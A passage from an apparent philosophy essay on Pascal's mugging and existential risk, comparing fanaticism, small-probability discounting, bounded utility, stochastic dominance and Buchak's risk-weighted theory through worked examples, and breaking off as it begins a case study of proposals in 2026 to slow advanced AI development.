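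Beckstead and Thomas raise a more technical problem, a version of the St Petersburg paradox. In the modern form of the game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, …), so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. The game is therefore better than any prize it can give. Now imagine two independent games of this kind, A and B. Whatever B's owner won, they would want to exchange the winnings for a ticket to A, even though A is no better than B. Fanatics face this problem even if they reject expected value, because their view implies that there is always a series of prizes in which a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain.

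Fanaticism also leads back to Pascal's wager. By definition, a fanatic prefers any chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite prize to any sure finite good. An infinite prize at the same probability is better still, so she must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to every finite good. She then faces the problem of rival gods too.

Fanatics need not pay every mugger, however. Fanaticism concerns payoffs that grow while their probability stays fixed, and a mugger may become less credible as he promises more, as in Pascal's first answer. But a fanatic can keep her wallet only if she estimates the probability to be low enough, and she must hand it over if her estimate is slightly too high.

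### Does it matter what happens in other galaxies?

Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity. Suppose that one option would create N happy lives with probability p, and another would create n lives with probability q, where N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy, which nobody here can affect, will contain n happy lives in exactly those cases in which the first option would succeed. In total, the first option then gives n + N lives with probability p, and the second gives n lives with probability p + q. The first therefore offers far more lives at a very slightly lower probability. Timidity implies that, for some numbers, this is not an improvement. A timid person must then sometimes reject the obviously better option because of a galaxy she can't affect.

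The argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to both options never changes which is better. Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that separability leads to a contradiction. His proof uses three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n, and then tosses a separate bonus coin.

| Lottery | Lives if the bonus coin lands heads | Lives if it lands tails |
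|---|---|---|
| W | 2^n | 2^n |
| X | 1 | 2^(n+1) − 1 |
| Y | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 1 |

W gives 2^n lives with probability 1/2^n, so it gives 2 lives with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. X and Y each give 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so W is better than either. By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy must then be better than running X here and Y there. But X and Y together always produce 2^(n+1) lives, exactly as many as two copies of W, so neither pair can be better.

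Russell concludes that either separability is false or something besides the number of lives matters. A restricted version of separability can still support fanaticism, but only with stronger assumptions elsewhere. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds all the remaining consistent views very strange. This seems a fair summary of the debate. Anyone who refuses the mugger on principle can point to serious problems on the other side, but still needs a rule for refusing, which should not also condemn the programme by accident.

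### Treating small probabilities as zero

The oldest such rule is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714 as an answer to the St Petersburg game, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". One sets every probability below a threshold to zero and then maximises expected value as usual. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within a day, which such men do not worry about. Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^−16).

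At either threshold, the mugger's 10^−20 counts as zero, so the victim keeps the wallet. The programme's 1% counts in full, so its tenfold advantage remains. For probabilities between these two, the result depends on the threshold.

| Chance of making the difference | Buffon's threshold | One in a million | Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme as a whole: 1 in 100 | counts | counts | counts |
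| One of a million contributors to it: 1 in 100 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Kosonen's donor of $10,000: 1 in 10 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |
| The pint: 1 in a quadrillion | ignored | ignored | counts |
| The mugger: 10^−20 | ignored | ignored | ignored |

Under Monton's threshold, Balfour's Pascal has to buy the drink. Under Buffon's, each of the million contributors can ignore their own share of the programme, even though the group can't ignore the whole. This is the slicing problem again, and a discounter has to decide whether the threshold applies to one person's act or to the joint effort.

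This decision is easy to miss because the rule is usually stated as a threshold on the probability of outcomes. In Thornley's story of the coin, hell has a probability of about 50% whether or not the victim pays, which is far above any threshold. Someone who ignores only improbable outcomes will therefore still count the minuscule change in that probability that the stranger claims to make, and will end up paying him. To refuse, the victim must discount the chance that paying makes the difference, and that chance is always specific to the person choosing.

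Monton argues that the rule applies to individuals because a person lives only once, and a single life is too short for such small chances to average out. This weakens a common defence of expected value, that it gives the best results over a long series of gambles. Wilkinson accepts that the argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. He thinks it has less when they are trying to improve the world, because countless other people are also taking chances and some of the long shots will succeed. His reply works for asteroid defences with independent chances of success, but not for payments to the mugger, which all succeed or fail together.

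The philosopher Smith defends discounting tiny probabilities because people with limited time can't calculate to unlimited precision. If they may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, he argues, they must also be allowed a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson answers that the same reasoning applies to the margin. If someone may ignore probabilities up to ε, she must be allowed some imprecision about ε, so she may also ignore probabilities up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually 1.

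Some prospects have so many possible outcomes that every one of them falls below the threshold. If a machine picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random and awards that many years of life, each exact result has a probability of zero, and a discounter has nothing left to count. Beckstead and Thomas repair this with what they call tail discounting. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small slice of probability at each end and uses those extremes only to break ties. This handles the machine and still refuses the mugger, whose prize is at the extreme end. (It doesn't refuse the stranger with the coin.)

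But tail discounting still has a sharp cutoff. A chance of 10^80 lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of one life just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. Wilkinson thinks this is at least as absurd as fanaticism. It is also awkward in practice, since nobody knows real probabilities that precisely.

Discounters also take long shots. Suppose a man with Buffon's threshold meets the devil and values every extra year equally. He accepts 9,205 trades and refuses only the next one, which would take his chance of survival below 1 in 10,000. He too will almost certainly die that night. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, tries to block the series of trades by applying the discount twice, and assumes that each fall in probability is itself below the threshold. But the first trade lowers the man's chance by 1 in 1,000,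 and the falls stay above Buffon's threshold until his chance has dropped to 10%. The post itself recommends ordinary expected value for falls of that size.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Another way to refuse the mugger is to deny that the value of outcomes can grow without limit. If utility is bounded, each additional life or happy year still makes the outcome better, but by less and less, so the total approaches a ceiling. For someone who maximises expected utility, this is the only way to avoid fanaticism, because without a ceiling, for any probability ε, however small, some prize is more than 1/ε times as good as the sure thing.

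A simple function of this kind, chosen here for illustration, is

u(n) = n / (n + 10^10),

where n is the number of people in the world. A world with nobody in it has a utility of 0, a world of 10 billion has 0.5, and no world reaches 1. The mugger can therefore add at most 1, however many lives he names, and at a probability of 10^−20 his offer is worth at most 10^−20. Adding the first person to an empty world is worth about 10^−10, and adding one to the present population about 3 × 10^−11. The offer is worth much less than a single life, and naming a larger number hardly changes it. If a life is worth $2 million, the offer comes to less than a tenth of a cent.

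The programme protects a world whose utility is u(8 billion) = 8/18, or about 0.444. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.444 = 0.0044. Losing 8 million people lowers utility from 0.4444 to 0.4442, a cost of about 0.0002. The benefit is roughly 18 times the cost, compared with ten times under plain expected value. The ratio is higher because, under this function, losing a small part of a large population lowers utility by less per person than losing everyone does.

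This result depends on measuring the whole world. Someone might instead apply the function to the difference her own choice makes. Saving 8 billion people at 1% is then still worth 0.0044, but the loss of 8 million is u(8 million), or 0.0008, and the ratio falls to about 5.5. If we also replace the 10^10 in the formula with 10^7, so that utility reaches half its maximum at 10 million lives, the programme fails badly, with a benefit of only 0.01 and a loss of 0.44. It fails whenever the halfway point is below about 900 million lives. A ceiling low enough to make 8 million deaths nearly as bad as 8 billion is hard to defend, but bounded utility does not rule it out.

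The ceiling works well in the devil case, but less well in others. If we apply the same function to years of life, the dying man makes 13 trades and then stops, with a 98.7% chance of living another 10 trillion years.

One problem is that similar choices receive different answers at different scales. Given a choice between one life for sure and a 50% chance of three, someone who uses this function in an otherwise empty world takes the gamble, because both prizes are too far below the ceiling for it to matter. If we multiply both prizes by 10 billion, the sure thing is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so she takes the sure thing. Wilkinson finds this incoherent when the prizes are units of moral value, because he says each unit is by definition worth as much as the last. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either this kind of dependence on scale or the sharp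 cutoffs that come with discounting.

With a ceiling on value, the value of helping people also depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose the past contains the equivalent of 10^15 good lives if the historians are right and nothing of value on balance if they are wrong, and that the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million. One policy gives the living a benefit equal to a billion lives if the historians are right. Another gives a benefit equal to a million lives, and only if there was a conspiracy. By the formula, the first is worth about 10^−11, because the world is already so close to the ceiling. The second is worth 10^−6 × 10^−4 = 10^−10, ten times as much, so a rule meant to stop people from chasing remote possibilities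 favors the policy that helps only in the one-in-a-million case.

A ceiling on the value of good outcomes doesn't protect against threats, either. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill people, and a mugger could just as easily threaten to make them suffer. To refuse him, we would need to give utility a floor as well as a ceiling, which would mean that beyond some point further torture would hardly make the world worse. Beckstead and Thomas find that especially hard to believe.

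Ordinary caution can't replace the ceiling. In the philosopher Buchak's theory of risk, for instance, a cautious person weights good outcomes by less than their probabilities. But the weight for a given probability is fixed, so a mugger can still overcome this caution by promising more.

### Choosing only what no alternative dominates

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tries to do without thresholds and ceilings by proposing that an option is permissible unless another one stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket loses when the second wins, but it gives the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2. Almost every decision theory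 forbids choosing a dominated option.

Taken alone, the rule forbids very little. The mugger's victim is more likely to end up at least as well off as he is now if he keeps his wallet, but more likely to gain a vast number of lives if he pays. Neither option dominates, so the rule allows both. For the same reason, it allows someone to refuse the programme, or even to prefer a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

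Tarsney found that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule much stricter. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of killing one. The chooser cares about the total value of the world, most of which has nothing to do with her and which she knows only very roughly. For any total x, the gamble lifts the world from below x to x or above if it succeeds and the rest of the world is worth between x − 2 and x. It drops the world below x if it fails and the rest is worth between x and x + 1. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If her uncertainty is spread out enough that both ranges have about the same probability per unit of value, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x. Since this holds for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and she must take it.

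This doesn't take much uncertainty. Tarsney imagines someone 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of a central estimate. If failure still has a probability of 50%, expected value favours the gamble when the chance of saving two people is above 25%, and dominance requires it above about 25.2%. For 2,000 lives, expected value favours the gamble above 0.025%, but dominance doesn't require it until about 0.3%, about twelve times as high. The rule is therefore close to expected value for ordinary risks and more permissive for small chances of large benefits.

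How permissive Tarsney's view is depends on the spread of the background uncertainty, which he measures as the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the truth. If the alternative is saving one life for sure, the view can't require taking a long shot whose probability is below roughly 1 divided by the spread, however large its payoff. He thinks the spread is at least 10^9 lives, so this threshold is 10^−9 or lower. The threshold rises with the size of the sacrifice.

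We can work out the running examples in the same way, using the exponentially tailed distribution from his illustration. The programme is compulsory if the spread exceeds about 1.1 billion lives and optional below that. If the wallet holds $20 and a life is worth $2 million, paying the mugger becomes compulsory at a spread of about 10^15 lives. Between these two spreads, the rule requires the programme but lets the victim keep his wallet, which is what most people would want.

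The true spread may fall outside that range. One of Tarsney's reasons for thinking the uncertainty is large is the size of the universe, which extends far beyond the trillion or so galaxies we may be able to observe and has no known upper limit. Someone who takes this seriously could easily be uncertain by more than 10^15 lives, and would then have to pay. Tarsney accepts that his rule may require some gambles that look like muggings. He regards this as a surprising discovery about those gambles, because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is stronger than our intuitions about the gambles.

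Wilkinson uses the same effect to argue against anyone who accepts dominance but denies fanaticism. Suppose the relevant uncertainty is about how good life was in the Indus Valley civilisation 4,000 years ago. The chooser may have to take a long shot now, even though she knows that years of archaeology would remove the uncertainty and that, whatever they revealed, she would no longer think the long shot better. It seems irrational to ignore a conclusion that one is certain to reach. Russell replies that the general principle behind this objection is inconsistent with fanaticism too. In the case of the two St Petersburg games, for example, someone who holds B knows that she will want to exchange it for A as soon as she sees B's result, but she has no reason to prefer A beforehand.

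### The rules applied to both cases

| Rule | The mugger | The programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | pay | accept |
| Ignoring small probabilities | refuse | accept as a whole, though each contributor's share may count as zero |
| Bounded utility, for the whole world | refuse | accept |
| Bounded utility, for the difference one makes | refuse | accept, unless the ceiling is low |
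| Stochastic dominance | optional up to a spread of about 10^15 lives, then required | optional up to about 10^9 lives, then required |

There is therefore more than one consistent way to refuse the mugger and accept the programme. But a rule that justifies refusing the mugger doesn't automatically justify accepting the programme. That depends on choices unrelated to what the mugger says. A discounter has to say whose chance the threshold applies to, someone with a bounded utility function has to say what it measures, and a follower of Tarsney has to say how uncertain she is about the rest of the universe.

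People who defend work on existential risk sometimes argue that any view strict enough to dismiss it would also dismiss seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The earlier figures partly support this. Buffon's threshold rules out contributing to the programme, but also looking before crossing the road (about 8 in a million for each careless crossing) and rehearsing for engine failure (at most 1 in 10,000 per flight). A threshold of one in a million still rules out voting in an American presidential election (1 in 100 million).

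With a threshold of one in a billion, however, all three of these activities still count, and so does a career in AI safety, for which the most cautious estimate is also 1 in 100 million. Kosonen's donor, at 1 in 10 billion, falls below the threshold. Someone could therefore ignore that donation and still take all of these precautions, though the donor could answer that giving the same sum every year for forty years raises the chance to about 1 in 250 million, which is above the threshold.

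The comparison with seat belts does not show that Bostrom's reduction of 10^−20 is worth pursuing. No ordinary precaution depends on a probability close to that small, so a person with Monton's threshold can ignore the reduction and still buckle up, vote and inspect reactors. Bounded utility also removes nearly all of the reduction's apparent value without changing the value of a seat belt. With the function above, a world of 10^52 people is only 2.25 times as good as a world of 8 billion.

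## Weighing a certain cost against a moderate chance

No plausible rule for ignoring minuscule probabilities would exclude a 1% chance of preventing extinction, so the programme as a whole is not a Pascal's mugging, though it may still be a bad choice. It saves 80 million lives in expectation, ten times the 8 million it is certain to lose, but this comparison gives a life saved in expectation the same weight as a life lost for certain. Many people would say that a certain loss should count for more than a benefit that will probably never come.

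### Whether certainty adds weight

People treat certainty as special. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked students and academics to choose between imaginary gambles. The sums were in Israeli pounds, when a typical family's monthly income was about 3,000.

| Choice | Chose the sure or likelier result | Chose the other |
|---|---|---|
| Win 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
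| A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |
| Lose 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 8% | 92% |
| Lose 5 for sure, or a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 83% | 17% |

The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four. This can't change which option has the higher expected utility, however much someone values 3,000 and 4,000, yet the majority preference switched. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a guaranteed prize the certainty effect.

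With losses, people avoid certainty instead. In the third row, 92% preferred a gamble that loses 3,200 on average to a sure loss of 3,000. A society that treated lives the same way might refuse the programme just because its losses are certain. But in the last row, most people accepted a small sure loss to avoid a slight risk of a large one, as they do when they buy insurance. The programme looks more like this choice, since it gives up a thousandth of the population to reduce a small chance of losing everyone.

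The programme is incomplete insurance, though, because it removes only a third of the risk. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they were undecided about insuring some property. When offered a policy at half the premium with only an even chance of covering a loss, 80% turned it down. People seem more willing to pay to eliminate a risk than to reduce it, so the programme might be unpopular even with those who insure their homes.

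These percentages don't show whether the choices are reasonable. The economist Maurice Allais had already raised that question in 1953, with a problem usually given in roughly this form. Most people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of values for the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. The first choice implies that 11% of the value of $1 million is more than 10% of the value of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse.

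The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, first chose this way himself. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair of gambles, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble one picks, and the two pairs differ only in what those 89 tickets pay. Savage held that tickets that pay the same either way should not affect the choice, a rule he called the sure-thing principle. He decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers.

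Others kept their answers. They can say the 89 tickets do matter, because in the first pair they complete a guarantee, and a person may reasonably care about having one.

### Buchak's rule

Buchak's theory of risk generalizes this answer. On her view, people may differ in how much they care about a gamble's worse and better outcomes, just as they may differ in what they want. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) applies the theory to where to give money.

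The calculation starts from the worst outcome and climbs. If the possible outcomes, from worst to best, have values u₁, u₂ and u₃, the value of the gamble is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, since an improvement with a 40% chance gets a weight of only 16%. Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the day is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected value is 4, but with r(p) = p² the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

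The same function allows Allais's pattern. Suppose that $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. The sure million is then worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes the million. In the other pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so she takes the longer shot. (Squaring does not explain Kahneman and Tversky's first two rows, because the squares of the chances keep the same ratio after one divides both chances by four. A different r would.)

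There is a separate dispute about whether anyone may apply this caution to decisions about other people. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that choosing for others differs importantly from choosing for oneself, and argues that when we choose for others we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. One can reply that a decision for others should reflect their attitudes to risk, as a doctor should respect a patient's caution. Both sides assume that they know which option is the cautious one, but for the programme that depends on what one is cautious about.

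### Caution about the world, and caution about one's own effect

Apply the rule to the state of the world, with r(p) = p². Without the programme, there is a 97% chance that 8 billion people live, so the prospect is worth

0.97² × 8 billion = 7.53 billion lives.

With the programme, the chance is 98% and the cost is certain:

0.98² × 8 billion − 8 million = 7.68 billion lives.

After subtracting the cost, the programme is therefore worth about 148 million lives, roughly twice the 72 million that expected value gives. The break-even reduction in risk falls from 0.1 to about 0.05 percentage points, so a cautious person has more reason to accept the programme than someone who maximises expected value.

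Now apply the same rule to the difference the programme makes. Doing nothing makes no difference, so its value is zero. The programme costs 8 million lives in every case and has a 1% chance of saving 8 billion:

−8 million + 0.01² × 8 billion = −8 million + 0.8 million = −7.2 million lives.

On this calculation, a cautious person should reject it. She should reject even a version that removed the whole 3% risk for the same cost, since 0.03² × 8 billion is only 7.2 million.

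| Value of the programme, in lives | Expected value | Cautious, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by the state of the world | +72 million | +148 million |
| Measured by the difference it makes | +72 million | −7.2 million |

The two cautious results differ because one ranks possible worlds and the other ranks the differences the programme makes. Extinction is the worst possible world, so a cautious person who ranks worlds gives most weight to making it less likely. A cautious person who ranks differences gives preventing extinction the least weight, because it is the best difference the programme can make. The worst is losing the 8 million without changing whether humanity survives. That loss ranks the same whether humanity would have survived anyway or dies out despite the sacrifice.

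Buchak distinguishes three kinds of project that can have the same expected value. Suppose that the future has a small chance of being terrible (−100), a small chance of being wonderful (+100) and will otherwise be neutral (0). A steady programme, such as handing out bednets, adds about one unit in the neutral case. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of the terrible outcome by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as an attempt to settle Mars, raises the chance of the wonderful outcome by the same amount. Each adds one unit in expectation. Someone who is cautious about how the world turns out prefers the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. Someone who looks only at the difference she makes ranks the insurance and the ticket equally, since each has a 1% chance of adding 100.

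Caution about the world can also count against survival. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a vast and happy future and a 1 in a million chance of one that is vast and equally miserable. Expected value gives the happy future 100 times the weight of the miserable one. With r(p) = p², the happy future gets a weight of 1 in 100 million and the miserable one about 2 in a million, 200 times as much. A measure that raised both probabilities by the same proportion would then look bad. The programme's figures cover only people now alive, so they leave out this possibility. Someone who fears a terrible future more than extinction should not rely on them.

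### Is it reasonable to want to make a difference?

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) criticises difference-making risk aversion, which is caution about one's own effect. The paper describes two donors with $1,000 each. Mustafa can support bednets or deworming, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing may fall to 25%. Evie can fund a health charity, or work on extinction risk that has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of making the difference. Many people in Mustafa's position split their money, and many in Evie's choose health, even when they agree that the alternative has the higher expected value. They often attribute this to risk aversion, but that explains their choices only if the risk they want to avoid is achieving nothing themselves.

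Greaves and colleagues call it an anecdotal observation that many donors choose this way. Buchak also suggests that the wish to make a difference may be one reason people divide even small donations among charities. Neither paper measures how common the attitude is or how much money it moves between causes.

Greaves and colleagues test the attitude with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world contains 10 units of good on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises these to 20 and 10. Option B leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to slightly more than 20. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B. But A is certain to add 10 units, while B adds either nothing or a little over 20. A person who is averse to making no difference will choose A if B's excess over 20 is small enough. With r(p) = p², she would choose A until B added 40 units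 on tails.

A second example involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives and does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked, so that if both people choose them, one saves four lives and the other saves none. If both have this attitude, they will each choose the safe project, and the result is certain to be worse than if both had taken the risk. With r(p) = p², they would do so even if the harm in each safe project were equivalent to 0.9 lives, for a combined net benefit of 2.2 lives instead of 4.

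The damage can be much greater. Suppose extinction is certain unless somebody prevents it, and 100 countries each have a defence that would cost 8 million lives. Exactly one defence will work, and nobody knows which. Each country has a 1% chance of making the difference, so by the calculation above each puts the value of acting at −7.2 million and declines, and everyone dies. Kosonen found the same failure in ignoring tiny chances, but the chances in this case are not tiny.

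Such examples don't quite prove that the attitude is incompatible with caring about the world. Well-meaning people also get bad results when they misjudge what others will do or disagree about the facts. Greaves and colleagues answer that those bad results come from people's beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo's comes only from what they want. But Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument isn't conclusive. In one of their own examples, two people who care only about the world get a worse result because one is more cautious than the other.

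The attitude can be defended without appealing to the good of the world. Someone who gives to a malaria charity and saves children has done something significant with her life. If she gives everything to reducing a risk and nothing comes of it, her sacrifice has, in one clear sense, been for nothing. Monton argues on these grounds that an altruist need not maximise expected value in Pascalian cases. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this is coherent for people who want their lives to have meaning *through* doing good, since such people would be choosing what does less good. But Greaves and colleagues don't claim that benevolence is all that matters morally.

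This seems a respectable reason for a private person to prefer the malaria charity, but it is a poor reason for a government to reject the programme. It is hard to see why citizens should accept a greater risk of extinction so that their government can be more confident that it has achieved something.

Even a very cautious person who cares about the world may end up agreeing with expected value. Buchak notes that her rule never prefers a stochastically dominated option, so Tarsney's result about background uncertainty applies to anyone who follows her rule, whatever their attitude to risk.

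### Unknown odds

Many people dislike gambles with unknown odds even when they don't mind risk, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. If drawing a red ball wins $100, they prefer to draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They have the same preference if black wins instead.

One way to model this is to calculate the expected value at the lowest and highest credible probabilities and take a weighted average, with more weight on the worse result. Suppose the programme might lower the risk by zero to two percentage points. After the cost, it is worth between −8 million and 152 million lives in expectation, and someone would have to put more than 95% of the weight on the worse figure to reject it. If the programme might instead raise the risk by one point or lower it by three, the range is −88 million to 232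 million, and rejecting it takes a weight of more than 72.5%. The possibility that the programme backfires therefore justifies this kind of caution far more than the possibility that it fails.

Buchak finds that someone who dislikes unknown odds will prefer the steady programme to existential insurance with an uncertain effect. But that result holds the baseline risk fixed. Suppose the baseline could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, and the programme is known to remove a third of whatever risk there is. Someone who judges each option by its worst credible figure for the world looks at the 5% case, where the programme cuts the risk to 3.3% and is worth about 125 million lives after the cost, compared with 72 million at 3%. If she instead judges the programme by the smallest difference it might make, she looks at the 1% case, where it is worth about 19 million. She accepts it either way here, but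 at a higher cost, such as 50 million lives, she would accept it on the first measure and reject it on the second.

Greaves and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much danger humanity faces to begin with, and that there is no particular reason to think trying to reduce the danger makes its extent *more* uncertain. They add that the distant effects of health charities are highly uncertain too. The well-tested figures for bednets measure the effects on the children who sleep under them and are little help in predicting the effects over the next thousand years.

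### Who bears the cost

The cost, treated so far as a certain loss equivalent to 8 million lives, is in practice an estimate. A programme that turns out to be unnecessary may end early, which recovers lost income but not lives. Suppose a quarter of the harm comes at the start, and this stage shows whether the programme works, with an even chance that it doesn't. The expected cost is then 2 million + 0.5 × 6 million, or the equivalent of 5 million lives. A sacrifice that has to be made all at once and can't be undone needs a stronger case than one that can be stopped early.

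Whether a loss is certain also depends on whose loss is being considered. Suppose the whole cost is deaths, with the victims chosen at random from the entire population. The world is sure to lose about 8 million people, but each person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. The programme also raises humanity's chance of survival from 97% to 98%, so each person's own chance of living rises from 97% to 0.98 × 0.999 = 97.9%. Nobody who cared only about surviving could reject the programme, however cautious they were. Yet a society that applied Buchak's rule to the difference its choice makes would reject it for everyone.

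If everyone knows in advance who will die, the total is the same but the moral problem is different. For the inhabitants of one region, the chance of living would fall from 97% to zero so that other people's chance could rise by one percentage point. They could object without making a mistake about probability. Many moral theories would support their objection, on the grounds that people may not be sacrificed for others without their agreement, or that killing is worse than failing to prevent deaths.

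A milder version of the issue arises when the cost is money. At $2 million a life, the programme costs $16 trillion, or $2,000 for each person on Earth. That is about two weeks' income for somebody who earns $50,000 a year, but it is two years' income for somebody who lives on $1,000 a year, and taking it could kill them. If everyone instead paid the same share of their income, each person would pay roughly a seventh of a year's income. The two arrangements raise the same sum but do different amounts of harm, so an estimate of C should include that harm as well as the money paid.

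Consent matters for the same reason. A volunteer may accept a dangerous job that nobody could fairly force on her. A government can't ask everyone individually, but it can put the programme to a vote, spread the burden and compensate those who lose most. People may not have consented to inaction either. If a few people create the danger by pursuing their own profit or curiosity, everybody else bears a 3% risk of death that they never agreed to, so opponents of the programme can't claim that inaction leaves people alone.

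### What else the resources could do, and how often the bill returns

A sacrifice that passes the break-even test is better than nothing, but it may not be the best use of the resources. The programme costs $16 trillion and saves 80 million present lives in expectation, or one for every $200,000. Wilkinson's donor could prevent a death from malaria for $2,000. If both figures are right, the first billion dollars would save 500,000 lives through bednets and 5,000 through the programme.

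Bednets could use only a small fraction of $16 trillion at that price. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so at about $2,000 per death prevented, $1.2 billion a year would be enough to prevent every death, and the cost per death prevented would rise long before the last one. Once the cheapest opportunities have been funded, the programme may be the best remaining use of the money. There may also be cheaper ways to lower the same risk, and those should be funded first. But an alternative counts against the programme only if somebody would pursue it, and a government that rejects the programme might cut taxes instead of buying bednets.

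The sacrifice may also have to be repeated. Suppose the cut in risk from 3% to 2% covers a century, and maintaining it requires a sacrifice equivalent to 8 million lives every decade. The total is then equivalent to 80 million lives, which eliminates the tenfold advantage.

Different dangers may each seem to justify a separate sacrifice, but the reductions in risk can't add up to more than the total risk. If humanity faces a 3% chance of extinction this century, at most three programmes can each remove a full percentage point. Someone who proposes a tenth such programme must think that the total risk is higher or that some of the earlier programmes didn't work. The burden also grows heavier with each payment. One programme takes a seventh of a year's income, so seven in the same year would take all of it. A society therefore has to compare the programmes instead of approving each one because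 it looks worthwhile by itself. It should begin with those that reduce the risk most cheaply and stop when the next would cost more than it is worth.

Repeated payments don't by themselves make the programme a mugging. A mugger can come back every day with the same story, but the people who run the programme should have something to show after ten years, such as evidence that the danger is real or that their methods reduce it. If they don't, the case for another payment is weaker than the case for the first.

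### When 1% still feels Pascalian

Accepting Pascal's wager could require years of religious observance and an effort to believe what one thinks is false. Someone might feel cheated by that demand even if the religion had a 1% chance of being true and there were no rival gods. Similarly, someone urged to spend most of her working life on a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe may say that it feels Pascalian, while agreeing that 1% is not tiny.

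She objects to giving up so much when there is a 99% chance that it will make no difference. She can see this by changing one part of the offer at a time. She would surely accept the same 1% chance if it took only an afternoon, so she does not think 1% is too small to count. She would probably feel that she had to sacrifice her career if doing so were certain to prevent the catastrophe, so the size of the sacrifice is not her whole objection either.

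That is mainly a complaint about demandingness, mixed with some aversion to making no difference. People give years to ambitions with similar odds, such as writing a successful novel or founding a large company, and nobody says they are being mugged. They chose the ambition themselves, and no one would have blamed them for choosing something safer. The person with the 1% chance may likewise be free to decline. To justify declining, she would need to argue that morality doesn't require such large sacrifices, or that she owes something to her family and her own projects. She doesn't need to claim that the chance is negligible, which would be false.

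She should also avoid counting her whole working life as the cost if she would earn a salary and enjoy the work. The certain cost is only how much worse that life would be than the one she would otherwise have led, plus the good she would have done in that other life.

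## A worked case: delaying advanced AI

Much of the argument about Pascal's mugging and existential risk concerns a real proposal to slow the development of advanced AI. Supporters think that more time would lower the chance that AI destroys humanity. Opponents object that everyone would have to wait longer for the wealth and medicine AI could bring. If AI would cure most diseases, some people who could have been saved will die during the delay.

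### What people proposed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI deliberately. They did not ask for a pause, but they thought companies were close to automating AI research and might then lose the ability to understand or control the results. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down, and White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him.

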